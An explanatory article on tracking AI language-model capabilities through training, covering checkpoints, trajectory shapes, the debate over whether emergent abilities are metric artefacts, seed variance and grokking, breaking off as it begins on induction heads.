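# Measuring AI capability across training and development, and how rises, falls and returns mislead

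## What it means to follow a capability over time

An AI language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps over days or months. Developers usually test the model after training and publish one score for each ability, such as the percentage of problems it solves on a mathematics test. Following a capability over time means giving the same test to saved copies of the model from different points in training, to the model before and after a change, or to successive versions. The series of scores is the ability's trajectory, and the last score is its endpoint. Two models can reach the same endpoint by very different trajectories, and the difference matters for working out what caused an ability or whether it will last.

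### Stages of training, and the checkpoint

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has had little practice at following instructions. Post-training gives it that practice. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that are graded highly more likely.

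Real projects add steps in between. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material with a lot of mathematics and code, then on 50 or 100 billion more so they could handle longer documents. Post-training added supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team argue that a release should make this whole path public, "not just its endpoint", and they published all their intermediate checkpoints.

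A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. An evaluator can load it and test it like a finished model, and the test leaves it unchanged. For *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, each from a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters). Every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 language tests. Each item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model got the item right if it assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The method suits partly trained models because it doesn't require them to answer questions.

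To measure most abilities that people care about, the evaluator has to prompt the checkpoint, collect its answer and mark it. A low mark may mean only that the checkpoint could not yet handle the test's format.

### Performance and capability

A model's performance is its score under one test procedure, while its capability is what it can do with suitable prompting or light further training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a failed test does not prove that the capability is absent. The word "tried" is awkward for a text predictor, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) offers a more usable definition, on which a model has a capability if it succeeds whenever its output is best described as directed at the task. On this view, evaluators cannot observe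 capability directly and have to infer it from performance on a variety of tests.

Infant stepping shows that performance can disappear while the capability remains. Infants make stepping movements soon after birth, then stop between about two and twelve months of age. Pauls, Macha and Petermann (2013), in *U-Shaped Development*, recount the experiment that explained why. Researchers took infants who had stopped stepping and held them in water, where their legs weighed less, and the stepping came back. The infants had put on weight faster than muscle.

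The gap between performance and capability can also change during training. *No Second Run* (2026) compared several test procedures on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and found that their relative results changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. A curve drawn with a single procedure would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in how well the procedure suited it. The paper's remedy is to run all the procedures and keep the highest score. This gives a better estimate of the best the model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

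Another approach is to give every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before the test. *ZGCM-1* (2026) did this for a model specialised in mathematics and search, and the model's score on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 35.83% at the end of general pre-training to 74.12% at the end of the next stage. But the last checkpoint had three passes over the fine-tuning data while the earlier ones had two, so some of the final gain may come from the extra pass. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, when models are compared with people, a close fit under one way of mapping outputs to an ability may weaken or vanish under another.

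### Four horizontal axes

A graph of ability "over time" has a score on its vertical axis, but researchers put at least four different things on the horizontal axis, and the resulting curves look much alike.

Most people think of following a capability over time as following it through one training run, in which the architecture and random seed stay fixed while the model sees more data. Of the four axes, only this one lets an evaluator watch a single model gain an ability and lose it again. One run cannot show whether a second would do the same, which is why Evanson and colleagues trained 48 models. It also doesn't isolate causes, since developers often change the data during training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) followed a model through five stages, and the third introduced both the first records of multi-step tasks and much longer documents, so an improvement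 at that stage could come from either.

A checkpoint from early in a long run can perform worse than a model trained to completion on the same amount of data, so it is an unreliable stand-in for one. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained to completion on 40 billion tokens with the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a run that went on to 160 billion, after giving both the same brief fine-tuning. On the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, the completed model found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 17.96% of problems, compared with 9.38% for the checkpoint. They attribute the gap to the training schedule, which makes smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, a stage the checkpoint had not reached. On simple multiple-choice tests the two models were only a third of a point apart, so the size of the error also depends on the test.

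Scale is the second axis. Each point is a different model, normally measured at the end of its training, and the curve shows how final ability varies with size. Claims that abilities "emerge" suddenly are mostly about this axis, and some researchers hold that the metric creates the suddenness. A scale curve doesn't show how any model on it changed during training. "Bigger" is also ambiguous, because it can mean more parameters or more training data. Qi and colleagues found that, with roughly equal computing budgets, a model of 1 billion parameters beat one of 4 billion on mathematics after fine-tuning, 14.1% to 11.3%, because the smaller one had seen four times as much text. When both had seen 160 billion tokens, the larger model led by 22.0% to 12.8%.

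Some findings carry over from one axis to the other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appear during pre-training in a fairly consistent order, in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. But models that acquire skills in the same order can still have quite different curves.

An intervention changes one thing about one model, and the evaluator tests before and after. This is the best of the four for establishing causes, provided there is an otherwise identical control. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on mathematics problems, and it scored 6.04% on a test of school arithmetic. When they trained the same base model on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning it, it scored 19.27%. Mixing some ordinary web text back in raised that to 21.01%. The mathematical text also lowered the model's general language scores, which they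 would have missed if they had used only the arithmetic test. An intervention cannot show how the ability would have developed if nobody had intervened.

The last axis is successive releases, which is the one the public sees. The base model Olmo 3 7B scores 49.1 on HumanEval, where its predecessor OLMo 2 7B scored 16.3. On *Jeopardy!* trivia questions, the newer model scores 60.4 and the older one 70.8. Both results matter to anyone deciding whether to upgrade. They do not show which change was responsible, because Ettinger and colleagues altered the training data, doubled the length of text the model sees at once in pre-training, and modified the architecture. The lower trivia score is also not a case of forgetting, because Olmo 3 was pre-trained separately and did not start with OLMo 2's knowledge.

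### Shapes of a trajectory

Five shapes cover most of what researchers report.

- A steady rise. Evanson and colleagues found that 95% of the tests their models eventually passed were already improving within the first 300 steps, including the ones the models mastered last.
- A plateau, then a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) continued the training of Llama 2, a model from Meta, on Basque text. When the mix included some English, test performance leapt by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Without English it never took off, although the model's skill at predicting text improved in much the same way in both cases.
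- A rise, then a loss. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a very small model that learned to follow a girl's name with "she". It scored 0.94 by step 925 and close to zero by step 3,500, with the evidence for the rule still in its training data.
- A fall, then a recovery. Early in training, the GPT-2 copies developed a bias towards plural verbs. Their accuracy on sentences that needed a singular verb dropped at first and climbed later, and on the simplest sentences they overcame the bias altogether.
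- A rise, a loss and a return. Many children say "went", then go through a period of "goed", then settle on "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped development, and Pauls and colleagues list proposed cases in movement, perception and language.

The last three shapes are non-monotonic, meaning the score both rises and falls. The shape can also depend on model size. Li and Sreedhar found the same rise and loss of the pronoun rule in the smallest models of Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints, but found no collapse in those with 410 million parameters or more.

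### Two runs with the same endpoint

Suppose a developer trains two models and saves five checkpoints of each. The scores below are invented and leave out the noise that also makes real scores vary from one checkpoint to the next.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Run B | 20 | 75 | 35 | 50 | 70 |

The endpoints are the same, so a report that gave only final scores would make the models look equal. Testing a few earlier checkpoints may not help. An evaluator who tests run B at checkpoints 1, 3 and 5 gets scores of 20, 35 and 70, which look like a steady rise, and misses both the peak of 75 and the 40-point fall that followed it.

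For *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues had parents of 11 infants record every day whether their child had shown each of 32 motor skills, such as standing or crawling. In 84.3% of the records, the skill came and went, on average about 13 times, before it settled. The researchers then deleted days to imitate less frequent observation. About half of these irregular records looked like a single step from absent to present with weekly observation, and 91.4% did with monthly observation.

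Tests of language models also leave gaps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examined Pythia at 27 checkpoints, 11 of them in the first 512 steps and most of the rest 10,000 steps apart. An ability that came and went between two of the later checkpoints would not show up in the results. Evaluators cannot know the right spacing in advance because it depends on how quickly the ability changes, which is what they are trying to find out. Unlike the parents, though, they can go back and test intermediate checkpoints if the developer kept them.

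Looking only at a final score can lead to three wrong inferences, and run B is a counterexample to each. One is that progress was steady. The evaluator with three test results would place most of run B's learning in the second half of training and look for its cause in the data used there, even though the model had already passed its final score by checkpoint 2. Summary statistics based on those three results can be wrong in the same way. Evanson and colleagues date the acquisition of a skill to the point where a model reaches 90% of its final accuracy, which here is a score of 63. Run B reaches that score at checkpoint 2 and run A at checkpoint 4, but both appear to reach it only at the end if the evaluator tests just checkpoints 1, 3 and 5.

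A model that lacks an ability now may have had it earlier in training. If run B had stopped at checkpoint 3, its published score would have been 35, and readers could not have told from it that the model had earlier scored 75. Other training records may not reveal the drop either. Li and Sreedhar saw no sign of their model's reversal in its loss curve, the running measure of prediction error that developers watch most closely. Anyone who has a copy of the earlier checkpoint still has a working model with the ability.

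An ability present now may also weaken later. Run B scores higher at checkpoint 2 than run A ever does, but one stage later it has lost more than half its score. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found a similar partial loss in the smallest Pythia model, where a measure of induction (the mechanism for continuing a pattern from earlier in the text) fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. Even a released model is only the point where someone chose to stop training, and training can resume. After publishing Olmo 3, its developers ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

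Pauls and colleagues describe the same problem in testing children. Children aged 4.5, 5.5 and 8.5 aimed their movements with the same accuracy. A score of 50 on run B is just as ambiguous. The model scores 50 on the way up to its early peak, on the way down, and again during the recovery, and what happens next is different each time.

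## Whether sudden abilities are created by the metric

Three-digit addition is one ability that seems to appear suddenly as models get bigger. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, take these figures from Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022), who also found that models' overall prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as they grow.

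The mismatch has two possible explanations. Something in the largest model may have changed abruptly, in a way that overall prediction error is too coarse to show. Or the models may have been improving at addition all along, and marking each sum as right or wrong made the improvement look abrupt. Which explanation is right matters for safety, because a real and unpredictable jump could give a larger model a dangerous ability without any sign of it in smaller ones.

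### The 2022 definition

Most researchers use the definition that Jason Wei and colleagues gave in 2022. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance. Chance is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero on an arithmetic problem. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities.

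The definition does not specify how to score the ability, and Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues recount that Wei's group compared accuracy with the models' prediction error on the same tasks, and the error generally fell smoothly even where accuracy jumped. On four tasks, however, including French–English translation and one about the periodic table, scores jumped even under metrics that gave partial credit. The creators of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, had also noticed that some jumps disappeared with partial credit.

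### How a gradual gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into an argument that others could test. It starts from the assumption that a model's accuracy on each token of an answer improves smoothly with size. Their grounds for this are scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and training data. They use this one as an illustration:

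loss = (N/c)ᵅ, with α below zero

N is the number of parameters and c is a constant, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. So p equals exp(−loss), and it rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Exact match gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and an error on one token makes an error on the next no more or less likely, the chance of getting them all right is about pᴸ. These are the results for an answer of 10 tokens:

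| Accuracy per token (p) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (p¹⁰) | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Expected number of wrong tokens | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line as p rises, while exact match hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02 percentage points to exact match, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 4 points, about 190 times as much. Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. With 100 tokens, exact match is only 0.6% when p is 0.95 but 37% when p is 0.99.

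A small test hides the start of the rise. When p is 0.5, the model gets about one answer in 1,024 right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. An evaluator with only the small test may conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

Having few models to test also makes abilities appear more sudden. GPT-3, the OpenAI model family in which researchers first reported emergent abilities, was open to public queries in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so even gradual improvement between them shows up on a graph as a single step.

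The pᴸ formula does not apply to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is usually a single letter. For these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sudden jumps to a metric that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can flip a question from wrong to right. This part of the argument is weaker because a test score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, and many of them have to flip at about the same model size for the average to jump.

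Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's errors are not independent, as their formula assumes. Suppose a model solves 90% of sums perfectly and gets every digit wrong in the rest. Its per-token accuracy and exact match score are both 0.9, but the formula predicts an exact match score of 0.35 for a 10-token answer. The formula therefore shows that a smooth improvement could produce a jump, but experiments are needed to tell whether this happened in real models.

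### Three tests of the argument

In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, performance improved gradually instead. Because the outputs were identical, only the metric can explain the difference between the two results.

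Testing on more generated questions showed that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

Berti and colleagues dispute how smooth the new curves are. Some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a leap from 10% to nearly 100% looks no bigger than a rise from 1% to 10%. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to show that small models score above zero, but the later leap is still large. Four models are also very few for any claim about the shape of a curve.

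For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results because they could not query most of the other models. They reasoned that if emergence is a property of abilities, it should appear under every reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an "emergence score". This is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of the cases in a list that Wei had labelled by hand.

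That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because a common metric will appear in more findings of every kind. The cut-off for emergence was also strict. According to Berti and colleagues, a combination of task, metric and model family needed an emergence score above 100 to count, and one whose four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. Even so, a few of the reported jumps may be due to chance, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put it at a million).

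Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. On some tasks, LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading. These jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. A network that labelled handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but its score jumped when it had to label several in a row correctly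 to get any credit. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that the jumps in language models arose in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the emergent abilities reported in language models up to then were probably a mirage, but they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Tasks that stay flat under continuous metrics

Scaling laws describe a model's average error over all kinds of text. The mirage argument holds only if the model also improves smoothly on the answers to the task in question.

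Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks where this did not happen. They trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb, regardless of model size. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, collections of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on no more than 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed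 close to chance on all four.

When the analysis was repeated with continuous metrics on the two sets of exam questions, the probability of the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same point as accuracy. These tests, at least, did not show the smooth improvement that the mirage argument assumes.

The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues show that this was not progress on the task. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and a model that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question to choose its answer. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore only means that the model has become less confident in its guesses, and their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below 2.2.

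Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. The published Brier scores are so low that Schaeffer and colleagues probably divided them by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than assigning equal probability to every option, and the jump reappears. This reading is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the scores.

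The finding has limits. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. Du and colleagues did not apply continuous metrics to the mathematics problems, where exact-match scoring would produce a long flat start anyway. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to their project, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

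Loss can also fail as a guide to ability. Llama 2 models trained on Basque text had similar loss but different test results. Still, loss seems a better guide than size. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because Meta had trained it on more and better text. A much smaller model could therefore reach a level of performance that had seemed to need an enormous one.

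### Averages that hide opposite trends

Performance can change even when the average score is flat. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 published models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU. They sorted the questions into 10 groups by difficulty and scored each group with a continuous metric based on the probability of the right option relative to the other options.

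On the easiest questions, performance rose with training compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest questions, it fell at first and rose later. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The jump began at about the point where the easy questions started to improve again. Five other tests showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

A more capable model can do worse on hard questions. One of Wu and Lo's examples is a question about which way heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a 29% probability to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a sensible answer without the "doesn't", and 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A model that has learned some physics but tends to miss the negation can score below one that guesses.

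Wu and Lo's results support both sides of the argument over metrics. Under the continuous metric, the jump disappeared on a set of questions in Persian, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but remained on MMLU and on an arithmetic test. Some of the contrast between easy and hard questions could also be a product of the method. Wu and Lo judged difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, so a question those models got right by luck counts as easy, and that luck would not carry over to the larger models.

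### One training run for each size

Scale curves normally have one model at each size. This is a problem for some abilities, because a second training run at the same size can give a quite different result.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to do addition, changing only the random seed. The models trained on examples of length up to 35 and were tested at length 40. At many sizes, their scores fell into a high group and a low group with little in between. Zhao and colleagues could draw either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment by choosing which run to plot at each size.

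Suppose a successful run scores 90 and a failed run scores 5, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises by 17 points at each step, from 13.5 to 81.5. But a single run will most likely score 5 at the two smallest sizes and 90 at the two largest, so a curve with one run per size will probably show a jump somewhere in the middle.

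The real results looked much like this. In most cases, the share of runs that scored above 20% grew gradually while the most common score jumped. The underlying odds changed abruptly once, at three layers. Smaller models did not learn to handle the longer sums, but some three-layer runs did very well. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated how big a model the task needs.

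To check whether exact match was responsible for the two groups, Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous metric, the model's highest loss on any token in the answer, and the groups remained. Two groups also appeared in a grammar experiment, in which small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler, wrong one. In most of the 80 runs with six-layer models, the model applied the correct rule every time, and in some it applied the wrong one every time, so an average score would not have described any of the runs.

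Repeating the full training of a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 copies this way and trained each on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% MMLU, one group scored near zero and another scored 25% or above, and the split also appeared in the loss. Above 20% MMLU, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%. A version of Qwen2.5 with three times as many parameters reached that score consistently with 10% MMLU.

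Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options. The copies near zero were failing to give valid answers, and much of the gap between the groups comes from learning to answer with a letter rather than knowing the subject. The jump in performance is therefore weak evidence of a jump in capability. Prompting can have a similar effect. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that emergence disappeared from all but two tasks when the prompt had no worked examples.

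It is unclear how far the results on random seeds extend to full-scale training. The 80 copies of Qwen shared most of their parameters, so they were not 80 independent runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025) in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages across runs, although a few runs were very different. Splits like those in the addition experiment may occur only on certain tasks, and only at sizes near the point where a task becomes learnable.

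### When only a complete answer is useful

Some critics accept the arithmetic behind the mirage argument but object to the metrics it recommends. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, it is only one token away under edit distance, but its answer is wrong by 7,000. Edit distance measures how much the answer looks like the right one, not how well the model can add.

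Users also often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number won't reach the intended account. In the table of 10-token answers, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.7 is right 3% of the time, so nobody could rely on it. At 0.95 it is right 60% of the time, and with some checking it could save a person work. The model is really more useful, even though the expected number of wrong tokens falls only from 3 to 0.5. The same would apply to a harmful task with many steps that all have to succeed.

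A continuous metric is better for tracking whether models are improving at a task, while exact match is better for testing whether they can do it yet.

### The debate since 2025

Many of the tests in this debate are now easy for leading models. Berti and colleagues give a score of 96.4% on GSM8K for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and newer models are considerably more capable. Leading models have passed the particular thresholds that researchers argued about, but researchers still disagree over how to explain them, and recent studies point in different directions.

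Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share, the models memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above the threshold, they learned the facts. The transition was sharp when they measured it by loss, a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring can't have caused it. This is better evidence of a real jump than most benchmark results, because the researchers controlled what there was to learn and how often it appeared.

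Sun and Wang (2025) came to almost the opposite conclusion using data from a public leaderboard. They found no sharp jump in the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks, or of 4,569 models on six harder ones. The curves were gradual and often wavy. But a leaderboard pools models with very different designs and training data. If each model family jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still be gradual, so the result doesn't rule out jumps within a family.

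Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a benchmark curve of any shape is the wrong evidence of emergence. In physics and biology, they say, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is now enough to predict its behaviour. To show this in a language model, researchers would have to find the internal mechanism behind an ability, and Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard. This standard is useful for explaining an ability, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous needs a forecast, whether or not the ability counts as emergent in this sense.

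### Smooth in hindsight or predictable in advance

Calling a sudden ability a "mirage" can mean that the curve is smooth under some metric, or that someone who had only the smaller models could have predicted the jump. Researchers can establish the first claim afterwards by rescoring outputs from existing models. To support the second, a forecaster has to choose the metric, fit the curve and commit to a number before seeing any result from the larger model. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good evidence that some curves are smooth, but rescoring GPT-3's outputs did not test a forecast.

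Smoothness helps with forecasting, but less than one might expect. When the estimate of p is slightly off, the percentage error in pᴸ is about L times the percentage error in p. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and the true figure is 0.95, they will predict a score of 35% on 10-token answers and see 60%. On 100-token answers, they will predict 0.003% and see 0.6%, which is more than 200 times higher.

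Multiple-choice scores pose a different problem because they also depend on the wrong options. For example, three models of increasing size might give the right option probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, and its strongest rival 15%, 35% and 30%. The right option's probability rises steadily, but the models' answers are right, then wrong, then right again. Du and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2023 experiment by Xia and colleagues, in which right and wrong options both became more probable for most of training and diverged only near the end. A forecast based on the right option alone would have missed this late divergence.

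Schaeffer returned to the problem in 2024 with a larger group of colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They ranked metrics by how closely each one follows training compute. Wu and Lo report that the probability of the right option, as a share of the probability given to all the options, followed compute more closely than the Brier score did. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, also depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

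Wu and Lo also tried to predict jumps. They note that earlier forecasting methods usually fit the curve to data that included models beyond the jump, which a real forecast would not have. Their own method uses only models below the jump. They fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extend both, average them, and convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method captured the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve did not. On arithmetic, the standard curve gave a decent forecast but missed the acceleration.

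This is closer to a real forecast, but it still relied on hindsight. Wu and Lo judged by eye where each jump occurred, using the complete curve, and chose the type of curve for each group to suit the shapes they had already seen. Someone with only the smaller models' results would not have known where the jump was, or that performance on the easy questions was about to turn upwards.

A method from Snell and colleagues (2024) relies less on the shape of the curve. They fine-tuned small models on the task whose performance they wanted to predict, which made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They then measured how this shift varied with the amount of fine-tuning data. According to Barez and colleagues, the resulting formula can predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That would give useful warning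 to a developer who increases compute in modest steps, but it would not have been enough for GPT-3, whose two largest models differ 26-fold in parameters alone.

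## Progress that test scores do not yet show

Within a single training run, a test score can stay flat for thousands of steps while the model learns the skill that the test measures. The best-understood case is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A small model soon gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones. After much more training, it quite suddenly gets the new ones right too. Researchers who look inside the model during the flat period can see the skill developing. If the same were true of dangerous abilities in large models, developers could have some warning before any test score changed.

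### Grokking in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model had one layer and learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 wraps around to 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

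Accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100%, because the model had memorised them. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then rose steeply to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. The mirage argument can't explain this delay, because the test loss, a continuous metric, also stayed high.

By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It treats each number as an angle. Turning through one angle and then another adds the two numbers, and going past a full turn takes care of the wrap-around. To answer a + b, the network gives every candidate answer c a score of roughly this form:

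score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

These five values of k are the model's "key frequencies". Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. One cosine alone would be a poor guide, because an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 when k is 14. But the same answer scores −0.99 when k is 35. If we add all five cosines with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores about 1.4.

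Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the key frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The network therefore does seem to add in this way.

### What happens during the plateau

Once they knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it had been present at each point in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a model's internals to track a mechanism as it forms.

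Restricted loss is the model's error when only the key frequencies are left in its output, and it falls as the mechanism for adding improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed. Removing them greatly increases the error of a model that uses those frequencies to calculate its answers, but has little effect on a model that has memorised its answers, because memorised answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies.

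The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a set of components that carry out a computation together. During circuit formation, the model gradually stops relying on memorised answers to the training sums and starts calculating them. Its training score can't show this because the answers are right either way. Its test score doesn't show it because the memorised solution still interferes with the new one.

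The model switches from memorised answers to a method for adding because of weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the parameters towards zero. The method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps during this removal, after some 8,000 epochs in which the method was forming with no visible effect on test scores.

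The delay depends on the set-up. Without weight decay or something similar, the model did not grok, and with enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks, and have not shown that its numbers carry over to the pre-training of large language models. Grokking proves that a flat score can hide a lot of progress, but gives little evidence of how often that happens in larger models.

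### Induction heads

Induction heads form during training in language models of many sizes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads are a type of attention head, a component that lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict C.

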